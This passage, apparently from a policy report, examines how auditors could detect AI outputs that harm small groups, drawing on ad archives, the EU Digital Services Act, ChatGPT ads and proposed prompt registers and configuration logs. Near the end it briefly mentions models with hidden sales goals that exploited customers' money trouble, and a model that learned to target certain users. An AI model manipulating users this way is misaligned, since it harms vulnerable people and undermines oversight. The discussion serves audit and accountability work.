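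The limit depends heavily on ε. In the Gemini image study, ε was at most 0.04 for each conversation. If forty of those conversations had shared a fault, the formula would have limited the chance of detecting it to about 5%, again with 1% false alarms. The limit would have disappeared only at about 115 conversations.

The 200 victims in the running example are well above the limit when ε is 1. A provider could count the people who received a particular false statement, add the noise that this ε requires, and publish the result. There is less than a 1% chance that the noise would change the count by more than 5, so a count of 200 would be easy to distinguish from zero.

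If the 200 stay hidden, then, the cause is something other than the theorem. A random sample of 250,000 conversations would probably include none of their harmful ones, and a minimum group size would drop the one or two that it might include. The provider may also never have asked the question that would reveal them. It can't solve this by asking every possible question, because the questions share one privacy budget. If one person's data could affect the answers to 1,000 questions and the total ε were 1, an even split would leave 0.001 for each question. The typical noise in each count would then be about 1,400 people, enough to hide the 200.

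### Letting someone see the small groups

A public report has to protect small groups because anybody can read it. A provider could use a lower minimum group size, or none, for results that only a few people see.

The simplest way to find errors that reach only a few people is to send restricted alerts to the provider's own staff. Anthropic's safety version of Clio already works without a minimum group size and can trace results to accounts, so staff could warn the people affected or their operator. They would need to search for the model's mistakes as well as customers' misuse. For example, software could compare each operator's system prompt with its public website and alert a reviewer to any contradictions. That check would have caught the out-of-date boiler rule. Unlike a differentially private report, it would work as well for three tenants as for forty.

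But the provider would be auditing itself, and outsiders couldn't tell how many alerts it had ignored. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic sent its Safeguards team clusters that described misuse. This usefully links research to enforcement, but those clusters had already met the minimum.

Outside auditors could instead get access in stages. At first, an auditor would receive what Stanford, Oxford and METR received, which is as far as the 2026 pilot went. If something looked wrong, the auditor could ask to see smaller groups, under a confidentiality agreement and on the provider's own computers. In the last stage, the auditor would read a few conversations with the personal details removed, to check whether the clusters' titles were accurate. EU law already lets vetted researchers request some data from large platforms.

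A small group might never show up in the first stage, so auditors would need another reason to move to the second. A paired test or complaints collected by a charity could provide one. For example, if a charity's test found that refugees received worse advice about deposits, an auditor could ask the provider for the answers real users received to similar questions.

Staged access would also be slow. Anthropic, which describes its pilot as slow and resource-intensive, began working with the three groups in February 2026 and published early results in August, when two of them were still completing their write-ups. A provider that deletes ordinary API logs within 30 days would have to set aside a protected copy at the start so that the logs still exist for the later stages.

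Secure hardware could let a provider analyse conversations that its own staff cannot read. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google already uses. It relies on trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that keep their memory encrypted and can prove which software they are running. A user's device encrypts the data and attaches a policy listing the software allowed to process it. A key service, which also runs in sealed hardware, releases the decryption key only to that software. Within the sealed environment, a language model can answer questions about each upload. Another program combines the answers into totals, with noise added for differential privacy, and Google's staff see only those noisy totals.

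Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* presents this as a way for developers to learn about common uses and failures. Unlike Clio, the system doesn't require outsiders to take the provider's word about privacy. Google publishes the code and records the policies in a public log, so anyone can check which programs had access to the data. The privacy guarantee assumes that the chip maker isn't colluding with the provider. The system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the length of an encrypted file or the time a program takes to run.

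Secure hardware might persuade more customers to let a provider include their conversations, which would reduce the gaps in coverage. It wouldn't reveal very small groups, because the published totals still contain noise, and it wouldn't prove that the provider had carried out a proper audit. Cheu and colleagues leave the analysis of each upload out of the policy because the privacy guarantee holds whatever that analysis is. An outsider can therefore confirm that the totals are private without knowing what the language model was asked. To make the system useful for auditing, the provider would also have to put the auditor's question in the policy and show that it had run the question on all the relevant conversations.

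## What public ad archives record and where they fail

Several social platforms keep an *ad archive*, a public, searchable record of advertisements, their sponsors and their targeting. Each ad has its own entry, so one that reached forty people can be as well documented as one that reached millions. Platforms can publish these ads because advertisers pay for strangers to see them, whereas an AI provider can't publish its users' conversations.

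### Ads that only their audience sees

If a lender puts a misleading poster in a bus shelter, competitors and reporters can see it. But if it buys an online ad and has the platform show it only to veterans in one county, hardly anyone else will know the ad exists. A politician can use the same tools to promise one thing to pensioners and the opposite to students.

The problem drew attention after the 2016 US presidential election, during which foreign advertisers had posed as Americans on Facebook and some Russian advertisers had paid in rubles. Facebook (now Meta) opened an archive of US political ads in May 2018. Google and Twitter soon had archives too, but Twitter's listed only a few hundred advertisers while Facebook's covered 126,000 pages, according to NYU Tandon's *Researchers report widespread disclosure violations in political advertising on Facebook*.

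Facebook later expanded its archive to include every ad currently running on its platforms, but it kept only the political ones after they ended. The early archive also left out most of the information about how advertisers chose their audiences, which is what an auditor of narrowly targeted ads most needs. In *Increasing Transparency Around US 2020 Elections Ads* (2021), Facebook offered this information for US political ads, but only to researchers who applied for access.

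### What EU law requires

Facebook wrote these rules for itself and could change them. The EU's Digital Services Act made ad archives compulsory for the largest platforms and search engines that carry ads. The European Commission designates these services, which must have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. It designated the first nineteen in April 2023, and the archive duty now extends to ChatGPT's search function, according to *Explaining VLOSE* (Rijo, 2026).

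The duty is in Article 39 of the act. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 39 DSA*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists what the archive must include:

- the content of the ad, including the name of the product or brand and the subject matter
- the person or company on whose behalf the ad appears
- whoever paid for it, if that is someone else
- the dates when the platform showed it
- whether the advertiser aimed it at particular groups, and the main criteria for including or excluding people
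- the total number of people it reached, with a breakdown by EU country for targeted groups
- posts that users have declared to be commercial, such as an influencer's paid recommendation

Anyone must be able to search the archive by several criteria at once, and software must be able to query it through an API. Each entry must stay in the archive while the platform shows the ad and for one year afterwards. The archive must not contain personal data about the people who saw the ad, and the platform must make "reasonable efforts" to keep the information accurate and complete.

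### Ads that never get in

Facebook's original archive depended on advertisers to declare that their ads were political. If an advertiser didn't, and Facebook noticed only after the ad had started running, it stopped the ad and archived it without a sponsor's name. Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy, in *A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library*, collected nearly 3.7 million US ads from the archive's first year and found that 357,099 named no sponsor. Advertisers had spent at least $37 million on those 357,099 ads.

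In the archive, 54.6% of pages never named a sponsor for any of their political ads, but those pages accounted for only 2.4% of the spending. The archive therefore looked nearly complete when measured by spending. The gaps were mostly among small advertisers. The researchers understood that Facebook gave ads extra checks once they had reached many people, so an ad for a tiny audience was less likely to get those checks.

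Edelson and colleagues could not count the ads that Facebook had missed altogether, because those weren't in the political archive. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook’s Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, found a way to do it:

1. They listed every page with at least one known political ad, in 71 countries.
2. From July 2020 to February 2021, their software visited the library's website about once a day and copied all the ads those pages were running, political or not.
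3. Fourteen days after first seeing an ad, the software checked whether Facebook had labelled it political.
4. The researchers identified pages that were clearly political, whose ads all had to be declared under Facebook's rules, and counted the ones that neither the advertiser nor Facebook had labelled.

The researchers' dataset contained 33.8 million ads, including 4.2 million that advertisers had declared political or Facebook had detected as political. To see how often Facebook's labels were right, three of the researchers read a random sample of 300 US ads that Facebook had detected as political.

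| Ads that advertisers had not declared | Number |
|---|---|
| Facebook labelled them political, correctly | 32,487 |
| Facebook labelled them political, wrongly | 40,191 |
| Political, but Facebook missed them | 116,963 |

Facebook found only about 22% of the undeclared political ads, and 55% of the political labels it applied to such ads were wrong. Some mistakes came from matching a word, as with a shop called "Mayors". Both figures are rough because they apply the US error rate to the whole world. They also count an ad as correctly labelled if the three people who reviewed the ads couldn't agree about it, which happened with 23% of the sample. The reviewers agreed that an ad was political in only 22% of cases.

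Facebook missed under 3% of the political ads in the study, because most advertisers declared theirs. The archive was therefore good at recording ads from honest advertisers but poor at recording the rest. The true number of missed ads must be higher, since the study left out pages that had never run a known political ad. In some countries, Facebook missed ads from clearly political pages at up to 53 times the US rate.

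Even when Facebook caught an undeclared ad, it often did so late. About 55,000 of the detected ads had been running for more than a week or had probably already finished. Adding them to the archive helped researchers but not the people who had already seen them.

Article 39 calls for archives of all ads, which avoids the question of which ones are political, but ads can still be missing from them. For Mozilla's *Full Disclosure* (2024), the research company CheckFirst captured 100 ads on each of several platforms between December 2023 and January 2024. After 24 hours, it looked for the same ads in each platform's archive.

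| Platform | Ads found out of 100 |
|---|---|
| YouTube, LinkedIn, Snapchat, X | 100 |
| AliExpress | 99 |
| Pinterest | 87 |
| Instagram, TikTok | 83 |
| Bing | about 75 |
| Google Search | 67 |
| Facebook | 65 |

With only 100 ads per platform, the margin of error for Facebook is about 9 percentage points. Some of the missing ads may have turned up later, since Google takes up to 72 hours to add certain ads. Google assembles others from interchangeable headlines, text and images, so the version a tester saw might not match the one in the archive. The testers had trouble matching any of their 100 Booking.com ads to a particular entry, and they gave up trying to match ads on the fashion site Zalando.

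The test is a better check on widely shown ads than on narrowly targeted ones. An ad aimed at a few hundred pensioners would rarely reach CheckFirst's testers, so an archive could omit every such ad and still score 100.

### A full archive that nobody could search

X's score of 100 also shows that a complete archive can be of little use. When Mozilla and CheckFirst tested X's archive, the only way to see the records was to choose an advertiser, a country and a date range, then wait five to ten minutes for a spreadsheet that linked to each ad instead of showing its content. Researchers could look up an ad they already knew about, but they couldn't check whether anyone was targeting Polish nurses with false job offers unless they knew which advertiser to choose.

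On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for faults in its public ad archive, in its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. CADE's *Commission fines X €120 million for breaching transparency rules* lists the archive's faults, which included missing information about what ads contained and who had paid for them, and delays that made the archive hard to use. The fine also covered X's paid blue checkmarks and its restrictions on researchers' access to data (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

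The Commission gave X 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing its ad archive and researchers' access to data, according to ANCOM, the Romanian regulator. TikTok had faced similar complaints in May 2025, but the Commission instead accepted binding commitments from it, including one to archive each ad in full, as it appears in a user's feed.

Outsiders had to wait to see the Commission's reasoning. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* describes how the full decision surfaced through the US House Judiciary Committee at the end of January 2026, without the Commission's involvement. The Commission published the 181-page document months later, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*.

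### Ads that disappear later

Facebook promised to keep political ads for seven years, but Edelson and colleagues found that 7,817 ads they had already downloaded were no longer in its archive. Facebook had retroactively exempted some, such as news publishers' ads, and seems to have withdrawn others after advertisers disputed the "political" label. Most of those withdrawals were probably justified. One of the researchers read 300 of the removed ads and judged that 79% didn't belong in the archive, but the rest included ads from candidates for office.

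Facebook had also lost many ads by accident. After the researchers contacted the company, it restored 46,210 ads, on which advertisers had spent at least $7.4 million. A later outage, which Facebook didn't announce, made 40% of the archive inaccessible. Researchers could discover such gaps only by comparing the archive with another source, such as an earlier copy.

Some advertisers try to hide what their ads showed. Social Media Lab's *The Hidden Game* describes scam ads on Facebook and Instagram before Canada's election in April 2025. A scammer would submit a harmless ad for approval, such as one for running shoes, and then replace the picture with a fake endorsement from a politician. After a few hours the scammer switched back, so a moderator who followed up a complaint would see only the harmless version. One ad had six versions, four showing shoes and two showing politicians. The ad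 library listed it as active from 14 March, but it had run for only 22 hours in total, in short bursts.

When Meta catches such a scam campaign, it often deletes the page and all its ads. The scammers had not declared their ads as political, so the ad library kept no record of them, and the lab's only evidence was its own screenshots.

EU law closes only part of this gap. If a platform removes an ad for breaking the law or its own terms, Article 39 requires it to delete the ad's content and the names of the sponsor and payer from the archive. The dates, targeting, reach and reason for removal remain. This keeps the archive from publicizing a scam after the platform has taken it down. But an investigator might learn that a platform removed an ad aimed at older people in Ireland and never find out what the ad promised or whether the same company is running other ads.

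### What archives have uncovered

Despite these faults, archives have revealed campaigns that would otherwise have been almost impossible to see. Edelson and colleagues used software to find 172 clusters of pages that ran nearly identical ads but named different sponsors, then read the ads to work out each cluster's purpose. Many were innocent. For example, AARP, the American retirees' organisation, ran the same ads on 46 local pages and named each page as the sponsor of its own ads.

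Sixteen clusters looked like fake communities, and together they had spent $3.8 million. One consisted of 23 pages with names such as "Our Part Of Ohio", "Union Patriots" and "Gathering Together", which was aimed at black women. The pages began with mostly harmless posts for each group and later added political ads, often on several pages at once. The cluster spent $163,539, an average of $23 per ad, which implies about 7,000 ads. The average person in Iowa saw these ads about six times as often as the average person nationwide.

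A reader who came across one of these ads would have seen a local page with an opinion. The pattern appeared only when someone could compare thousands of ads, including the very small ones, and broad monitoring of AI outputs usually doesn't allow that kind of comparison. But the researchers did not think the archive held enough data to prove that a cluster was inauthentic, and with so little information on targeting, they had to infer some of the intended audiences from the text.

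The same method exposed 13 pages that posed as local businesses and sold questionable loans and health insurance. The archive's limited audience data showed that the pages had promoted their "TrumpCare" health plans to people aged 65 and over. The researchers suspected that the pages had aimed their home loans at veterans and police officers, but couldn't check.

Journalists have used Facebook's archive too. During the 2020 US presidential race, the journalism site Storybench used it to find a group showing older men ads that attacked candidate Elizabeth Warren over alleged investments in private prisons.

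It is harder to show that archives have led to penalties. X was fined for running a bad archive, not for another offence that someone used the archive to prove. Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 in 2025 for four breaches of its rules on scam ads, but the government also had an AI system for scanning ads and a website for reporting fraud, so the archive may have played no part. The clearest sign that archives put pressure on a platform comes from Meta's staff, who complained in 2024 that regulators kept using the Ad Library to show them groups of similar scam ads.

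### How Meta cleaned up the searches

In 2024, Japanese regulators were upset about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, including fake investment schemes and AI-generated celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify the identity of every advertiser. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*, first published on 31 December 2025, describes Meta's response based on internal documents.

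Meta's staff realised that the regulators were searching the Ad Library as a "simple test" of how well the company was dealing with scams. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads there. Then they ran those searches repeatedly and deleted fraudulent-looking ads from both the library and Meta's platforms. They called this managing the "prevalence perception" of scams. According to the documents, the aim was to make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

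Within a few months, the staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and they found none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent member of Japan's ruling party told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not introduce the verification rule.

Meta then used the method elsewhere. Its staff built long lists of keywords for each country to match what regulators might search for, and added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for markets including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Meta also changed the library to show only active ads by default, which hid scams it had already blocked. Whenever an ad came up in a new search, Meta's systems checked it again and could remove it.

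Meta estimated that introducing verification worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%. In its own tests in places that required verification, scam ads fell by as much as 29%.

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that removing scam ads from the library was not misleading, because Meta also removes them from its platforms. He argued that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms, and said user reports of scams had fallen by 50% over the past year. He also disputed that Meta had tried to stall regulation.

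Stone is right that the deletions, which the regulators' searches prompted, protected people from those scams. But the deletions also made it harder for the regulators to judge how many scams were left. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches return 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, the searches will show a 100% fall in scams when the real fall is 5%. The searches miss the other 9,500 ads because they use different words, perhaps because they target people the regulators hadn't thought about.

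The documents don't show how many scam ads remained outside those searches in Japan, so the real gap could be much smaller than in this example. The fall in user reports doesn't show this either, because Stone's figure was global and, as the Instagram survey suggested, most people who have a bad experience never report it. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the clean-up "regulatory theater".

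A regulator's searches return a sample of the ads on a platform, which represents the rest only if the platform treats both the same way. Meta could see which words people were searching for, so it could clean up the ads in those results more than the rest. It could do this without falsifying any entries, so an inspector who checked every ad in the results would have found them all genuine. The automatic re-check causes a similar problem even without any intent to deceive, because a search can lead to the removal of the ads it was meant to count, and anyone who repeats it will get a cleaner result.

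### What makes an archive worth searching

The surest way for auditors to hide their queries from the platform is to copy the whole archive and search the copy on their own computers. Facebook's tools made this difficult. When Edelson and colleagues studied the archive, the API returned ads only for a given keyword or page. When Le Pochat and colleagues tried the website, it stopped loading after 7,800 ads from a page, even if the page had more than 50,000. They still collected the ads by automated copying, which Facebook's terms may forbid. Edelson and colleagues recommend that an independent organisation collect and analyse all the data that platforms publish, which would also make it much harder for ads to vanish unnoticed.

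Copying an archive doesn't help an auditor find ads that were never in it. To find those, the auditor has to compare the archive with ads that people saw, and for narrowly targeted ads those people must belong to the targeted group. For instance, a charity for older people could ask its members to save screenshots of the ads they see for a month.

Good search tools still matter for people who can't copy millions of ads. Mozilla found that people could search Google's web archive only by advertiser or web address, which doesn't help someone who has seen a scam but doesn't know who is behind it. Meta's library allows searches for phrases such as "guaranteed profit", and Meta's staff noticed how useful regulators found this. Managers proposed removing the keyword search, but Meta kept it because it was wary of how regulators would react.

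An archive entry also has to describe the ad's audience specifically. Booking.com and Zalando used the same stock sentence about targeting for every ad. On AliExpress, the entries for 65% of the ads in the test lacked either targeting criteria or a breakdown by country. An auditor could find all of those ads and still not know whether any had gone to a small group.

Sponsors' names are useful only if the platform checks them. In 2018, a reporter from Vice bought Facebook ads falsely labeled as paid for by candidates for the US Senate, and Facebook ran them under those names. Facebook later began checking the names advertisers gave.

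A platform could keep the full entries for removed ads in a section restricted to regulators and approved researchers. The public wouldn't see a scam ad again, but investigators could compare its text with ads that were still running. Without such a section, the archive loses the content of the ads that the platform judged harmful.

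## Public records of model outputs modelled on ad archives

From January 2027, EU law will require OpenAI to publish an archive of the ads in ChatGPT. The duty applies because the European Commission added ChatGPT to the Digital Services Act's list of very large online search engines on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for the list. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI must also assess the risks of its service, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

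OpenAI doesn't appear to have opened the archive yet. In August, PromptMarketing's *PromptAds*, the store page for a browser extension, noted that ChatGPT had no official ad library. OpenAI has until January, when the new duties start to apply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

The archive will cover ads, but most of the outputs that concern auditors are answers. ChatGPT's ads are starting to resemble its answers, which makes the ads harder to archive.

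### What an entry could show

OpenAI began selling ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and only people on the Free and Go plans see them. ChatGPT had 20,000 advertisers in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, which also reports that ChatGPT has a weekly audience of 1.2 billion people and shows ads in 89 countries.

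Cox placed a test ad on ChatGPT and reported in *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* (2026) that advertisers can target people by email address or phone number. An advertiser uploads a list and OpenAI matches it to accounts. The list must match at least 25,000 users before the advertiser can show them an ad, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026). This minimum prevents a fraudster from targeting an ad at a list of only forty pensioners.

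But advertisers can use shorter lists to exclude people. A scammer could upload the addresses of journalists and fraud investigators so that they never see the ad. Under Article 39 of the act, an entry should at least show that the advertiser used an exclusion list, though not who was on it.

An ad can also reach a small audience through its subject. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a language model that works out what a user wants over several messages before OpenAI runs an auction for the ad space. An ad for a rare-illness treatment would reach few people even if the advertiser uploaded no list. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), advertisers supply "context hints" that the system uses to judge which conversations suit the ad. If a lender's hint were "worried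 about bills", an archive could publish those words without revealing that the model had mostly picked people who had just lost their jobs.

EU law bans ads that use sensitive data, such as a person's health or religion, to profile people. According to TNW's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised*, the ban may not cover ads in ChatGPT, because the ban applies to online platforms and the Commission designated ChatGPT a search engine. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between Search and Platform*, argue that ChatGPT is both, because it stores what users type and the custom GPTs they create, which are versions of ChatGPT with users' own instructions. If regulators accepted this argument, the ban might apply.

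### What volunteers have recorded

PromptMarketing, a Dutch marketing consultancy, built the PromptAds extension because only the people who see a ChatGPT ad know that it exists. The extension records each ad's advertiser, text, link and format, and when the user saw it. Users can choose to add the ads they see to a public library. The extension never records the conversation, which protects the user but hides what prompted the ad. It also can't show who else saw the ad or how the advertiser chose its audience.

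The extension had five users in late August, days after an update. Far more people would have to run it to find narrowly targeted ads. If an ad reached 25,000 of ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU, then by the 3/*p* rule about 19,000 randomly chosen users would need the extension for a 95% chance that at least one of them saw the ad. The extension's users are also unlikely to be typical ChatGPT users, because PromptMarketing designed it for marketers who want to watch their competitors.

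Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports on an audit that used 91 simulated accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads. An audit of this size can detect a difference between large groups, but it would have only about a 9% chance of encountering an ad that reaches one user in a thousand.

### When the ad is a conversation

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents, chatbots that businesses pay for. A person who clicks an ad can start a labelled conversation with the business's agent inside ChatGPT. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that OpenAI describes this conversation as separate from ChatGPT's own answers and from the person's original chat. The test involves selected advertisers in the United States, so the EU archive won't cover the format unless OpenAI brings it to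 Europe.

Suppose a lender sponsors an agent and 50,000 people talk to it. They all click much the same ad, but each has a different conversation. An archive entry containing only the ad would omit the agent's loan recommendations.

Ordinary chatbot ads are becoming less uniform too. OpenAI is introducing tools that adapt an ad's wording to the conversation and translate it into the user's language, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (Choi, 2026). Adblock Plus' *Ads in AI Report 2026* (2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot writes a sentence related to the user's request above the sponsored content. An archive that kept only the advertiser's original text would omit the wording each user saw.

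OpenAI can't simply publish the agents' conversations. People tell a lender about their wages and debts, and OpenAI promises in *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* that even advertisers get no access to private conversations.

It could publish the agent's setup instead. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI tests a ChatGPT ad format where the click opens a conversation* (2026) describes a version an analyst found in OpenAI's ad-buying tool before the September announcement. OpenAI would first build a profile of the business from its website. The advertiser would then add instructions, a list of products, connections to live data and forms for collecting customers' details. The format OpenAI is now testing may differ.

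Someone reading the setup could still miss the harm, because the models with hidden sales goals used customers' money trouble as leverage even though their instructions didn't mention it.

A better archive would let researchers talk to the archived agent. They could run a paired test by asking it about a loan, first as a customer with savings and then as one who is behind on the rent. OpenAI would have to keep the model and a copy of the product list for as long as the entry stayed in the archive. Article 39 predates ads of this kind, and nobody seems to have settled whether it requires an archive to include the agent's setup, let alone a working copy.

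### What researchers can request

Vermeulen and Lemoine describe two routes to other ChatGPT data. Article 40(4) lets approved researchers request data to study "systemic risks", such as those to elections, public health, children and mental well-being, and to check whether OpenAI is doing enough about them. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is already using it to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Article 40(12) lets researchers without that approval, including those at non-profits, get any data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. This second right is probably less useful for studying a chatbot than for studying a social network, because most chats are private.

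It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the first right covers. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, but not every chat involves a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They suggest the chat function might still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

Even a generous reading would leave out many narrowly targeted outputs. Wrong advice to forty tenants is hardly a systemic risk, although a researcher could ask how often products with few users give wrong advice. The housing association's assistant may also fall outside the designation, which covers ChatGPT, because it runs through the model API.

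### From ads to model APIs

An *output archive* is a proposed record, open to the public or to approved researchers, of what AI models say or are set up to say. For the model API, it could contain operators' instructions, samples of answers, or proof of which system produced each answer. The table separates existing law from proposals and from designs that only extrapolate from existing systems.

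| Record or rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Archive of ChatGPT's ads | EU law, with duties from January 2027 |
| ChatGPT data for approved researchers | EU law, with duties from January 2027 |
| Treating ChatGPT as a platform as well as a search engine | Proposal by Lorente and Gardhouse |
| Public register of operators' system prompts | Extrapolation from ad archives |
| Redacted sample of API outputs for approved researchers | Extrapolation from Article 40 and Anthropic's 2026 pilot |
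| Public log of model configurations | Extrapolation from Google's log for private analytics |

### A register of system prompts

A provider could publish a register with an entry for every product that operators build on its models. A product with forty users would get as much space as one with forty million, so the register would avoid the main weakness of totals and random samples, which is that small products are easy to miss in them.

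The provider already has most of the information, since the system prompt arrives with every request. Software could separate the instructions from details that vary between requests, such as a tenant's address, and save a new version whenever the instructions changed. The operator would add its name and the product's purpose.

Here is an invented entry for the fake bank helpdesk that talks to forty pensioners:

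| Field | Entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Hollin Customer Support | Operator |
| Purpose | Customer service for a bank | Operator |
| System prompt | "Explain that the customer's savings are at risk. Help them move the money to the safe account." | Provider, from the requests |
| Details added to each request | Customer's name, name of bank | Provider, from the requests |
| Tools | A form that collects phone numbers | Provider |
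| Dates of use | 2 to 23 November 2026 | Provider |
| Audience | 40 users | Provider, from the operator's user codes |
| Other accounts with a similar prompt | None | Provider |

Fraudsters often tell people to move their savings to a "safe account", so a fraud specialist might search the register for that phrase, and would find this entry. A bank could search for its own name to find helpdesks it had never set up, but it would miss this entry because the fraudster's software adds the bank's name to each request, not to the system prompt.

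A careful fraudster could hide the script in the customer's side of the request, so the provider should also record any long passage that an account sends repeatedly, wherever it appears. The fraudster could also make the helpdesk look like a private test by using one user code for all forty pensioners.

The provider could scan system prompts for fraud without publishing them, but a public register would also let outsiders check them, and outsiders often know things that the provider doesn't. Only the bank can be sure that it has no such helpdesk, and a tenants' adviser could recognise the out-of-date boiler rule in the housing association's prompt.

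The register wouldn't help detect a fault in the model itself. The model that learned to exploit users who liked red did so without being instructed to, and a note saved in a user's memory wouldn't appear in any operator's entry.

### A redacted sample of outputs

Approved researchers could find some of these faults by reading the model's answers. The provider would sample conversations from each product, remove personal details and let the researchers read the results on its own computers.

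Suppose a provider handles 100 million API conversations a week for 50,000 products, and all forty pensioners talk to the helpdesk once in the same week. A random sample of 250,000 conversations would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of their conversations. If the provider instead took five conversations from each product, the sample would be the same size and include five of the forty.

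The fraudster couldn't avoid this by opening more accounts, because each account would add conversations to the sample. Hiding the helpdesk inside a popular game on the same account might work, so the provider should sample by system prompt or by repeated text rather than by account.

Removing personal details could make the fraud harder to recognise. If software replaced the bank's name with "organisation", a researcher couldn't ask the bank whether the helpdesk was real. The provider would do better to keep the names of large companies and remove customers' names, although the instruction to move the savings should look suspicious either way.

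A sample would probably be too slow to protect these pensioners. The groups in Anthropic's pilot waited about six months for published results from their study, and the fraud in the example lasts three weeks. A sample would be more useful for learning how often small products mislead people, which nobody seems to know. The researchers would also need facts from outside the log, such as the tenants' leases.

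### A log that shows who gets which system

Neither a register nor a sample would easily reveal a provider that gave a few people a different model. A tamper-evident log of configurations would let users check that they were getting the same system as everyone else. It could work like this:

1. The provider turns everything that shapes an answer, apart from what the user or operator supplies, into a short code called a hash. This includes the model, the provider's own instructions and the filters. Any change to them produces a different hash.
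2. It publishes the hashes in order, in a log that anyone can copy.
3. It attaches the current hash to every answer.
4. The user's app checks that this hash is in the log, and that its copy of the log matches one kept by an independent organisation.

Let *c*ₙ be the *n*th configuration, *H* the function that produces the hashes, and *h*ₙ the *n*th entry in the log. Then:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *c*ₙ)

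Each log entry depends on the one before it, so altering an old configuration would change every later entry. Anyone who had saved yesterday's final entry would notice. Web browsers already use similar logs to check websites' security certificates.

To single out forty people, the provider would have to list their configuration publicly, send them a hash that wasn't in the log, or show them a separate log. The last step, comparing logs, is needed to detect the third of these. If only volunteers among 10 million users compared logs, the 3/*p* rule implies that about 750,000 would have to do so for a 95% chance of including one of the forty. If every app compared logs automatically, the forty people's own apps would find the difference.

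The provider could still attach one system's hash to another system's answer. To rule that out, it would have to run the model on sealed hardware of the kind Google uses for its private analytics, but answering every user on such hardware is a bigger job than analysing usage data.

The log would also need to show the number of users on each configuration. OpenAI tries new models on small groups first, so several configurations could be valid at once. A user who saw that only forty people had their configuration would have reason to ask why.

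This design fails completely against the fake helpdesk. All forty pensioners get the provider's ordinary model with the fraudster's instructions, so every check succeeds. Adding operators' prompts to the hashes wouldn't help much. The real bank could publish its assistant's hash, but the fraudster controls whether the website the pensioners are using checks anything.

The log would also fail for learned targeting, because the same model can give different advice to someone who likes red and someone who likes blue. The log addresses deliberate changes by a provider or an insider. There is no documented case of either harming a small group this way, so the log would probably catch the fewest harms today.

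### Privacy, secrecy and evasion

People expect their chats, unlike ads, to be private, so only approved researchers, rather than the public, should see samples of outputs. Privacy is less of a concern with a register or a configuration log, because neither needs to contain conversations. A system prompt can still identify a small group, such as the one congregation an assistant serves. The register could list such an audience as "under 100", which would protect its members a little and be almost as useful to an auditor as the exact number.

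Operators may object that their prompts are trade secrets. Some have spent months refining them, and competitors would read the register. PromptMarketing already advertises its ad log as a tool for "competitive scans". Prompts can also contain information that criminals could use, such as the largest refund an assistant may approve without asking a person.

The provider could publish each product's purpose, dates and approximate audience, and show the full prompt only to regulators and approved researchers. But then the tenants' adviser couldn't find the boiler rule. As a compromise, verified organisations could search the hidden text for their own names, or an adviser could see the prompt of a landlord whose tenants have complained. Keeping prompts secret may benefit operators less than they think, since copies of several major chatbots' system prompts have circulated online.

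Operators can also lie. Facebook's archive was weakest where it relied on advertisers to declare their own ads, so the provider should fill in as much of the register as it can. In the invented entry, only the name, the purpose and the user codes depend on the fraudster's honesty. The provider could check the name against identity documents, although that would cost money and delay honest customers.

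The provider might itself have something to hide. Meta cleaned up the results of searches it expected regulators to make, and a provider could do the same with suspicious prompts. Outsiders should therefore be able to download the whole public register and search their own copies.

These designs would not cover a model that someone downloads and runs privately. A fraudster who moved the helpdesk to a rented computer would no longer appear in the register, the sample or the log. The housing association has no reason to make that move. A register would probably record honest operators well and dishonest ones badly, much as Facebook's archive did. That would still be valuable if most harm to small groups comes from honest mistakes, but nobody has measured how much of it does.

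### Transparency reports

Periodic reports cost less than a public archive of outputs. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* accompanies a report covering January to December 2025, and Anthropic publishes figures for banned accounts every six months. Such reports let outsiders follow a company's enforcement over time without exposing conversations or prompts.

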